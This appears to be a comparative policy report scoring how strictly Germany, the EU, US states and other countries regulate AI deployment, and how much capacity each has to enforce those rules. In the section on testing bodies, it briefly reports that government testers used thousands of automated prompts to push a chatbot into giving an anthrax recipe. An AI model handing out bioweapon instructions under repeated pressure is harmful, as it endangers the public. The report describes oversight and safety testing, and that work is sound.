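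Counting AI laws also misses older laws that don't mention AI. Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025, and Germany has no comparable statute. Yet the Italian law requires employers only to tell workers about AI, while a German statute from 1972 gives works councils a right of consent over many workplace systems.

Strategies are an even worse guide to strictness. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions, but the plan aims to promote American leadership in AI and remove barriers to it. They also describe the national AI statutes of Japan and Korea. A count of statutes would treat the two countries as equal, but the Korean act imposes duties on firms, while the Japanese act has no fines or criminal penalties for them.

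### Two published frameworks

Prabhakar and colleagues set out a method for scoring everything a national government has published on AI, including laws, strategies, guidance and budgets. The method has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and economic and social benefit. An evaluator scores each sub-criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cites the provision behind the score. If the evaluator can't tell whether a provision exists, they leave the item unscored instead of giving it a 1. The evaluator also sets a cut-off date and leaves out state and local law unless the study's stated scope includes it.

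They haven't yet scored any country in full, but they illustrate the method with one sub-criterion, legal status. The EU AI Act and Korea's act would each get 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get 2. Scoring legal status separates how detailed a rule is from whether anyone has to follow it, which a measure of strictness needs to do.

The overall score is a poor measure of strictness, however, because legal status hardly affects it. Each category carries 20 per cent of the total, and enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it carries 3.3 per cent. Legal status is one of at least four sub-criteria within enforceability, so it carries at most 0.83 per cent. Moving a country from no legal force to full legal force, from 1 to 5, would raise its total by at most about 0.03 points. The criteria for innovation and economic growth together carry 8 per cent,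 so a country could outscore a stricter one by funding more research.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) comes closer to measuring strictness because it considers only binding instruments. It classifies them by eleven features, including whether the law has passed, which sectors it covers, how the state enforces it, and whether it acts before or after harm occurs, but it doesn't combine these into a score. Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025, Canada's bill stalled, and Brazil's bill hadn't passed the lower house when the paper appeared, which left only the EU and Chinese rules as law among its five cases.

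The American order is also a doubtful case. The paper counts it as binding mainly because it made developers report the computing power they used to train large models, but a bank or employer using the finished model had nothing to report.

Neither framework has a line for workers' say over adoption, as the comparison below shows.

| Line on the coding sheet | Prabhakar and colleagues | *Comparing Apples to Oranges* |
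|---|---|---|
| Legal force | one sub-criterion of enforceability | condition for inclusion |
| Scope | stages of an AI system's life, range of risks | industry, government or individuals |
| Duties on deployers | testing, human oversight, accountability | reporting, audits |
| Rights of affected people | fairness, explanation, privacy, redress | ability to sue after harm |
| Workers' say | part of stakeholder inclusion | consultation while the law was being written |
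| Penalties | part of enforceability | criminal charges, fines, injunctions |
| Date in force | cut-off date for the whole assessment | whether the law has been adopted |

Global indices of AI policy are less useful for judging how strict a state's rules are. The Government AI Readiness Index, for example, covers 195 governments but measures how well each can use AI for the public, and a government can be very ready to use AI without having any rules on its use.

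### What EU law requires of deployers

The EU rule that matters most in December 2026 is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A firm can rely on exceptions, such as the person's consent, but must then offer human review. The firm must also assess the risks in advance and give people meaningful information about how the system reaches its decisions. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

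In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened this right in a case about Schufa, a German credit bureau. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. But the right doesn't apply when a recruiter or loan officer really weighs an automated recommendation before deciding.

The AI Act will close much of that gap. It classes most software for hiring, managing staff, scoring credit and deciding on public benefits as high-risk. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, watch for problems and report them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected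 workers before using one. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, six days before most were due to start.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on software that infers employees' emotions | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
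| Duties to label deepfakes and disclose emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | unchanged for deployers |
| Ban on using AI to make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for hiring, credit and public services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

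The new dates appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the new dates. The regulation also weakened a duty that had already applied for more than a year. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

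The delay also means that the right to an explanation probably can't be used until December 2027. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, describes it as a right to learn what role the system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right is outside the postponed chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027.

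The EU's other main instrument is the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. It bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotions or private conversations. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can demand a written explanation and a review. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated management systems. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive adds no points to the EU's score because it binds governments, and platforms have to comply only with the national laws that implement it.

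Article 2(11) of the AI Act still lets member states keep or introduce rules more favourable to employees, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's preamble also leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers in place (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 92*). Germany's strongest deployment rules are among the national rules that these provisions allow.

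### German works councils and technology

The Works Constitution Act of 1972 gives German works councils a right of consent over monitoring equipment. The Act covers devices "designed to" monitor employees' behaviour or performance, but the courts apply it to any device that could do so, even if the employer has no plans to monitor anyone. The rule therefore covers most workplace software, because most of it records who did what and when.

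If the employer and the works council can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement. A works council can therefore delay a system and bargain over its terms, for example to rule out dismissals based on the system's data, but it can't keep the system out permanently if the board approves it.

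In June 2021 an amendment, the Works Council Modernisation Act, added three provisions that name AI.

- Employers must inform the works council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and must discuss the effects with it.
- When a works council has to assess an AI system, the law presumes that it needs an outside expert, whom the employer pays for. Before, the council had to show that an expert was necessary.
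- The council's right of consent over guidelines for hiring, transferring and dismissing people also applies when AI draws up the guidelines.

The amendment adds less than it seems to, because the first provision spells out a duty that employers already had for new work processes, and the third applies an old right to a new way of writing guidelines. The provision on the expert is the main practical gain. Disputes continue over whether to widen or narrow these rights.

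The consent right has gaps because it covers monitoring rather than AI as such. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The employer couldn't see the accounts, so it couldn't use them to monitor anyone. The Act also protects only employees, so it doesn't help a rejected borrower. And it applies only where employees have elected a works council, which is the case for well under half of private-sector employees.

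France gives employees' representatives a weaker right than Germany does, over a similar range of systems. Firms with 50 or more staff must consult their elected committee before introducing new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended one company's pilot of AI tools because the pilot had started before the consultation was over. The committee's opinion doesn't bind the employer, though, so France scores 2 on workers' say, compared with 3 for Germany. Denmark relies on a national agreement between unions and employers, which requires larger firms to discuss new technology in joint committees. The definition of strictness used here doesn't count a collective agreement as a state's rule, which leaves Denmark with the EU minimum.

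### American rules, federal and state

Congress has passed no general law on using AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Federal controls on releasing frontier models aren't deployment rules, so they don't count here.

The federal government does regulate its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and offer an appeal where appropriate. These rules bind only public bodies and cover one field, so they score 2 points on the sheet for legal force and 1 each for scope, duties and rights.

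State laws are more demanding. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to tell employees and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also bans AI that has a discriminatory effect, and people can sue after filing a complaint with the state. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has required employers since October 2026 to say in mass layoff notices whether AI played a part.

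Colorado went furthest in regulating AI deployment, then scaled back its rules. Its 2024 act would have required deployers to take steps to prevent discrimination by algorithms, including regular risk assessments. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked the act in April 2026, two months before it was due to apply. The Colorado General Assembly replaced it in May with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

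The new act covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The deployer must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the software played. The person can then correct incorrect data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the result, and must not simply defer to the software. The act does not cover routine scheduling or workflow management.

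Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a firm usually gets 60 days to fix a breach first. The legislature budgeted for 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber complains that the promise isn't binding and wants at least another twelve months.

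California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, under the state's privacy law. Covered businesses must tell people in advance and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that many systems will not be covered because the privacy law applies only to certain businesses. The rules apply only where software replaces or nearly replaces human judgment, while Colorado's also apply where it merely influences a person's decision. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill restricting the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers.

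### Germany and the United States, line by line

The table scores the rules in force on 5 December 2026, except in Colorado's column, which scores the act that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Line | Germany, all law | EU law alone | German law alone | US federal | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Scope | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Duties on deployers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
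| Rights of affected people | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Workers' say | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Main rules in force since | 1972 and 2018 | 2018 | 1972 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Total from 2 December 2027, if nothing else changes | 18 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

German law alone scores 2 for scope because it covers hiring, management and public services. It covers public services through a 2017 rule that lets offices issue fully automated decisions only where a statute allows it and the official would have had no discretion. It scores 1 for penalties because employers who fail to inform their works council can be fined up to €10,000.

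Germany scores 16, but 13 of those points come from the EU minimum, which every member state gets. Germany's own laws add the other 3, all for workers' say. Their contribution will shrink to 2 in December 2027, when the AI Act starts requiring employers across the EU to inform their workers. To test whether German institutions produce strict rules, a forecaster should use the workers' say score, not the total.

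Germany will score the maximum of 18 once the AI Act's duties apply, because its rules will reach the top step on each line. A country that banned software from ranking job applicants would be stricter but would score no higher.

The result for the United States depends on whether the measure counts state laws or only federal ones. Suppose a retailer uses software to rank job applicants in January 2027, and a manager reads the ranking before choosing. In Ohio, ordinary discrimination law applies, but using the software creates no additional duties. In Denver, the retailer must tell applicants about the software, and a rejected applicant can ask for a trained person to review the decision. In Munich, the works council must agree to the selection guidelines, but if the manager weighs the ranking rather than simply accepting it, a rejected applicant has no right to human review until at least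 December 2027. Colorado will therefore have a stricter rule than Germany on human review in such cases for at least eleven months.

Weighting state scores by population gives a fairer American figure than using the strictest state's score. From January, Colorado scores 12, California 10 and Illinois 8, and everywhere else has only the federal score of 5. Using Colorado's score for the whole country would put the United States only 4 points behind Germany, though fewer than 2 per cent of Americans live in Colorado.

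(0.018 × 12) + (0.115 × 10) + (0.037 × 8) + (0.830 × 5) ≈ 5.8

Narrower rules in places such as Texas and New York City would add less than a point. State laws therefore matter a great deal to some deployers but barely change what the average American can expect. The score of 5 is better for predicting federal policy, and the weighted figure is better for predicting what a typical employer will face.

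Ignoring general law also lowers the American score. Federal credit law makes lenders give reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a program refused it, and borrowers can sue. Counting that rule would raise the federal score from 5 to 8, adding 1 point each for legal force, scope and penalties. Germany would still be far ahead, but the United States relies more than Germany does on such general rules, and any measure limited to technology-specific law will understate them.

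### Six other countries

These scores use the same sheet and date as the German and American ones, but they are rougher. A second person should code them independently before anyone relies on a gap of 1 or 2 points.

| Country | Legal force | Scope | Duties | Rights | Workers' say | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Korea | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
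| Switzerland | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Canada, federal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Canada, Quebec | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Australia | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The United Kingdom has no AI statute and instead asks existing regulators to apply five broad principles. Ius Laboris' *Managing the Machine*, a survey of experts at 29 employment law firms, places much of non-EU Europe in a similar group that relies on guidance. But the UK scores the same as EU law alone because it kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. A 2025 act lets British firms make more decisions by software alone, provided they tell people and offer human review. The UK's score is the same before and after this loosening, which is a weakness of the scoring sheet.

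Korea has both an AI statute and a privacy law that gives people rights over fully automated decisions. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least a year. Korea's 2 points for workers' say come from an older law that requires firms with 30 or more employees to discuss new technology and monitoring equipment in a joint council.

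Swiss data protection law requires firms to tell people about fully automated decisions and let them ask for human review. The responsible individuals can be fined up to 250,000 francs. The government announced in February 2025 that it would ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and amend existing laws sector by sector, according to CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*. The government has no plans for a single AI act.

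Canada's AI and Data Act died when Parliament closed its session in January 2025. A federal directive requires government departments to assess automated decision systems and explain their results. Quebec's privacy law, which covers more than a fifth of Canadians, goes much further, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to say in job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants.

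Australia proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024 and dropped the idea in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Its binding rules on AI apply to federal agencies, which must name an accountable official and publish a statement on their use of AI. From 10 December 2026, organisations must say in their privacy policies if they use software to make or substantially help make important decisions about people. This requirement will raise Australia's score from 4 to about 7 without a new AI law.

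Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Businesses that use AI have to cooperate with government policy, and the state can investigate, advise and publicise bad practice. Since the act imposes no specific duties on deployers, it scores points only for legal force.

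## Measuring a state's capacity to govern AI

A rule changes what employers and lenders do only if someone can detect a breach and act on it. Britain has one of the world's best-funded public bodies for testing AI models, with about six times the budget of its American counterpart, but it can't order a company to do anything. Germany and Denmark have far more people inside workplaces who could notice a breach, and they spend far more on people who lose their jobs. A country's type of economy predicts part of this pattern among Western countries, but not in Japan.

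Governance capacity includes four abilities, and a state can have one without the others. For example, officials may be able to show that a hiring program discriminates but have no power to fine the employer that uses it.

| Kind of capacity | What it allows a state to do | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | find out what AI systems can do and how they fail | budget and staff of the public testing body |
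| Legal enforcement | investigate deployers and penalise breaches | authorities in place, their staff, cases brought |
| Workplace enforcement | notice breaches inside firms | works councils, bargaining coverage, inspectors per worker |
| Absorbing job losses | support people whose work disappears | spending on benefits and active labour market policy |

### Public bodies that test AI models

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him how fast their systems were improving. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The British science ministry says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026). In one test, described in the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers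 lurking in AI* (2026), staff sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. The institute passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the fault. The government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The American equivalent, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the new name, describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, which it arranges through voluntary agreements. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts about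 $15 million for 2026 because the centre is also spending a loan from another federal fund. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million for a minimal version. NIST plans to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, if Congress agrees. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the British government's budget that goes to AI testing. That figure looks too high, because the US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government. Matching Britain's £66 million (about $88 million) would therefore take something like $350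 million, which is still more than twenty times what the centre has.

The centre also has problems besides money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it lost two directors within months, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its findings on how safely AI systems perform. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some of its work is still public, since NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. But the centre had only a minor part in the government's biggest decisions of 2026 on AI models, which were the export controls on Anthropic's strongest systems and the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Unlike Britain, which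 has strong testers but gives them no powers, the federal government used strong powers without relying much on its own testers.

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and a larger budget wouldn't change that. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the model was announced. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

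Unlike the other two, the European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to require developers of general-purpose models to hand over information, to evaluate the models itself and to fine companies that break the AI Act.

| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | about $15 million in 2026 | about €46.5 million set aside at its launch in 2024 |
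| Staff | over 100 technical staff | about 40 at most, judging by its budget | about 125 in 2025, many of them not testers |
| Access to models | by agreement | by agreement | by law if necessary |
| Power to fine developers | no | no | yes |

Britain is therefore the only support for the hypothesis that liberal economies lead in technical evaluation. The United States hosts most of the leading developers but spends little on its testing body. Canada, another liberal economy, started its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Britain leads more because of one prime minister's decision than because of how its firms raise money or train workers. The United States does have more expertise than its testing budget suggests, because the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies also employ people who can assess dangerous systems.

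These bodies are also of limited use for deployment rules. The British institute works mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. Checking whether a recruiter's software rejects older applicants requires a different kind of test, which a different regulator may be better placed to run. In 2024 the UK's data protection regulator audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools, found that some of the tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and made almost 300 recommendations.

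### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with AI models built in the United States or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries in that position, including Germany, Britain, Japan, Korea and Brazil. It reviews laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and records each provision on four matters: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. It also records where a careful search found no provision.

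Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Among the 136 testing provisions, only six are binding, and just two of those, one in the EU AI Act and one in Korea's act, put a duty on the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 let organisations assess themselves, and most name a kind of test without setting a pass mark.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues describe governments as first building the ability to observe models and putting off duties for the companies that make them. Britain, Canada and Japan all do this, although Britain and Canada are liberal economies and Japan is a coordinated one. Many absolute bans also lack oversight. Of the 39, 27 name no way of detecting a breach, mostly because they are in criminal laws and ethics charters that rely on complaints. Conditional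 bans more often have a supervisor, because governments tend to write them into existing regulatory systems.

The 22 per cent figure measures the share of a country's text that is binding, so a government with two binding sections and eighteen sections of guidance scores 10 per cent, and would score 100 if it withdrew the guidance. The figure covers only rules aimed at general-purpose models, which leaves out most of the data protection and employment law that binds deployers. Because the categories come partly from the AI Act, the EU was likely to look the most complete.

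The finding about powerless evaluation bodies is more reliable, since it depends on what the law lets each body do. But Schwab and colleagues coded legal powers, not staff or money, and formal powers can understate a government's influence. An expert they interviewed in Japan said firms take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, Japan gets more compliance than its law suggests, through the close ties between ministries and firms that Hall and Soskice would expect in a coordinated economy.

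### Who will enforce the AI Act

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will supervise the AI Act, and most missed the deadline. Denmark passed the necessary law in May 2025. Spain had already created a dedicated agency, and Italy gave the work to its digital and cybersecurity agencies in September 2025. Germany was slower, partly because its governing coalition collapsed in November 2024. In February 2026 its cabinet approved a bill that gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways. Denmark and Germany are both coordinated economies, and Spain and Italy are among the countries Hall and Soskice couldn't classify, so type of economy doesn't explain which states were ready.

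Naming an authority is also much easier than staffing one. Germany's Federal Network Agency has roughly 3,000 employees, but nearly all of them work on its older duties. Since July 2025 it has run an AI help desk for firms, which is useful but doesn't enforce the law. The AI Act requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' funding and staff, and those reports should become the best indicator of legal capacity in Europe. There will be few enforcement cases to compare until the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

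For now, the relevant regulators are the data protection authorities. Germany has a federal authority and at least one in every state, and they already apply the EU's rules on automated decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's commissioner fined a finance company €492,000 because it hadn't properly explained to customers why its software had refused them credit cards.

Colorado's new act combines strict rules with weak capacity to enforce them. It scores only one point below EU law alone on the coding sheet, but the legislature funded only 0.4 of a full-time post to enforce it, or about 830 hours a year. If one investigation took 100 hours, the office could manage eight a year, in a state with well over 100,000 employers. People whom the software wrongly rejects can't sue under the act. The attorney general could move staff from other work, and one well-publicised case might frighten many firms, so the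 small budget won't necessarily mean weak enforcement. But a forecaster couldn't detect the problem from the act's strictness score.

New York City's experience suggests the worry is realistic. Its law on automated hiring tools has applied since 2023, and the city received two complaints in the first two years. City officials checked 32 companies and found one breach. The state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

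### People inside the firm

Employees often know what software a company uses, but job applicants rarely do. Workplace institutions are therefore a cheap form of enforcement, because employees are already there to notice problems and the state doesn't pay them. In Germany, fewer than one in ten eligible private firms have a works council, but those firms are large, so about four in ten private-sector employees have one. Nearly all the biggest plants have one. German works councils also have a right to an outside AI expert, which gives them technical help that few labour inspectorates have.

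Collective agreements extend the state's reach, most of all in Denmark and much less in Britain and the United States. Bargaining coverage is a rough indicator of enforcement, because an agreement may cover pay but not software. It is becoming a better indicator in Europe, where many unions have already negotiated over the use of AI, according to a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute cited in *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* (Schaefer, 2026).

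Labour inspectors are the main alternative where unions are weak. The International Labour Organization's guideline for rich countries is one inspector for every 10,000 workers. The US Wage and Hour Division, which enforces federal pay law, has fewer than 800 investigators for about 165 million workers, or more than 200,000 workers each. The German customs unit that checks for undeclared work and minimum-wage breaches has more than 8,000 staff for about 45 million workers. The two bodies do different jobs, and American states have their own inspectors, so the real gap is smaller than the difference between these figures. Few inspectors in either country are trained to examine algorithms, but staffing still matters because an inspectorate that can't visit most workplaces is unlikely to find the algorithms in use.

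### Brussels makes the rules and governments hold the money

Spending on active labour market policy is the simplest indicator of how well a country could absorb job losses from AI. By this measure Denmark is well ahead of Germany, and Germany is well ahead of the United States. An advantage of this spending is that it doesn't have to be reserved for people displaced by AI, so caseworkers needn't establish whether software, imports or poor management caused a job loss.

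Most of Germany's points for strictness come from EU law, but little of its capacity to absorb losses comes from the EU budget. The treaties let the EU harmonise rules for its single market, as the AI Act does, but leave social insurance, taxes and training mostly to national governments. The one EU fund specifically for workers who lose their jobs in large restructurings, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, has €35 million in 2026–27, according to Schaefer. That is less than 20 cents for each worker in the EU. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the small American programme that has since lapsed, spent more than twenty times as much in 2019.

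The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that the European Commission specialises in regulation because regulating costs it little. Firms and national authorities pay for compliance, while benefits would have to come out of the EU's small budget. Applied to AI, his argument gives a reason to expect strict rules from Brussels whatever type of economy its members have. It also means that EU officials, unlike national governments that control both regulation and benefits, don't have to choose between restricting AI and compensating the people it displaces.

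The division leaves member states with the same rules but very different means of coping. Schaefer reports that 35.6 per cent of Swedish and Dutch workers were using generative AI in their jobs in early 2026, compared with 25.6 per cent of Italian workers, and that an OpenAI study found a higher potential for automation in Germany, Greece and Italy than in the most digitised economies. Italy may therefore have more jobs at risk and fewer workers ready to adapt. Estimates of potential automation are often poor predictors of job losses, and there is little evidence so far that AI has changed total employment in Europe. Still, an EU average for capacity would hide the countries where problems are most likely.

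### Do liberal and coordinated economies lead in different things?

The table puts three indicators side by side for the countries that best test the hypothesis. The spending figures are from before the pandemic.

| Country | Type | Public testing of AI models | Bargaining coverage | Active labour market spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | liberal | about $88 million a year | 27% | below Germany's |
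| United States | liberal | about $15 million a year | 12% | about 0.1% |
| Germany | coordinated | an institute without enforcement powers | about 50% | 0.6 to 0.7% |
| Denmark | coordinated | mainly through the EU | about 80% | close to 2% |
| Japan | coordinated | an institute that tests by agreement | under 20% | about 0.2% |

Germany and Denmark lead Britain and the United States in workplace enforcement and in absorbing job losses, but Japan doesn't. Its bargaining coverage is below Britain's. Its spending on active policy is near the American level because large Japanese firms have traditionally kept redundant workers on their own payrolls. Korea's bargaining coverage is also close to the American level, while France, which Hall and Soskice left unclassified, at least matches Germany on both indicators.

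The hypothesis holds for the European countries that inspired the typology, where coordination happens to go with strong unions and generous labour market programmes. A forecaster who already has figures for bargaining coverage and spending gains almost nothing from the label "coordinated", and one who relied on the label alone would badly misjudge Japan. Britain fits the expected liberal pattern better than the United States does. The budget package that gave its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million also included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

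### What the global rankings leave out

Several organisations publish a single score for how prepared each country is for AI, but countries with similar scores can have very different institutions for governing it. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policy, innovation, and regulation and ethics on a scale from 0 to 1. In its 2023 data, Denmark scored 0.78, the United States 0.77, Germany 0.75 and Britain 0.73. But collective bargaining coverage in these countries ranges from 12 to 80 per cent, and only one of them has a large testing institute.

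The index is reasonably well suited to its purpose of comparing how well 174 economies could benefit from AI, and it counts policies that help people change jobs. But its regulation component relies on broad measures, such as general government effectiveness and how well laws adapt to digital business. So two countries with good civil services get similar marks even if one has works councils in most large factories and the other has none.

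Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index ranked the United States first in 2024. The strength of the technology sector was one of the three parts of that year's score, so American companies raised the government's ranking. A large technology sector may help a government hire experts, but it also creates wealthy opponents of regulation and pays salaries that public bodies can't match. The British institute's top salary outside its senior leadership is £145,000, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers elsewhere to work there.

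Neither index measures how many officials can open an investigation, how many employees can block a system, or what legal powers the body that tests it has. The indices can help distinguish countries with working digital administrations from those without. The separate indicators are more informative for comparing Germany with the United States, though they are less complete and harder to combine.

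## Testing whether regime type predicts AI rules

A country's type of economy is a weak guide to how strictly it regulates AI. Coordinated economies do have stricter rules on average, but most of the difference comes from EU law. Among nine rich countries outside the EU, only Korea has a general AI statute that binds firms, and a single statute would fall in the coordinated group 44 per cent of the time by chance. American states share one type of economy, but the strictness of their rules varies by more than the average difference between coordinated and liberal economies.

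### Predictions beside scores

This section tests the prediction that coordinated economies write strict AI rules and liberal economies write loose ones. Most people would expect this from Hall and Soskice's two types, though Hall and Soskice never claimed it and parts of their argument support the opposite prediction. In the table, a score of at least 9 out of 18 on the coding sheet counts as strict.

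| Country | Type | Predicted | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | coordinated | strict | 16 | right |
| Denmark | coordinated | strict | 13 | right |
| Ireland | liberal | loose | 13 | wrong |
| Korea | coordinated | strict | 13 | right |
| Norway | coordinated | strict | 13 | right |
| Switzerland | coordinated | strict | 11 | right |
| Japan | coordinated | strict | 2 | wrong |
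| United Kingdom | liberal | loose | 13 | wrong |
| United States, federal | liberal | loose | 5 | right |
| Canada, federal | liberal | loose | 5 | right |
| Australia | liberal | loose | 4 | right |
| New Zealand | liberal | loose | low | right |

Ireland and Norway get their 13 points from the EU's data protection law, which applies in Norway because the European Economic Area extends most single-market law to it. National rules could raise either score. New Zealand's place is based on judgement rather than full coding. It has no AI statute, and its privacy law gives people no specific rights over automated decisions.

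Nine of the twelve predictions are right. But six of the seven strict countries, all but Korea, get most of their points from EU data protection law or a similar national law. The table therefore mostly shows which countries have legal ties to the EU.

Using welfare regimes instead doesn't help much. Esping-Andersen found Japan and Switzerland as liberal as the United States in how their benefits rank people. A forecast based on that classification would be right about Japan's AI rules and wrong about Switzerland's.

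### One law in 27 countries

The Digital Policy Alert database lists all 27 member states as implementers of the July 2026 regulation that postponed parts of the AI Act. The EU adopted both that regulation and the Act itself as single decisions, so the 27 entries should not be counted as independent national decisions.

Countries that copy AI rules from one another aren't separate pieces of evidence that regime type predicts those rules. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s against a comparison of marriage customs across societies, some of which had probably borrowed their customs from others. *The politics of AI governance*, a project at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, is studying how AI policies similarly spread between countries.

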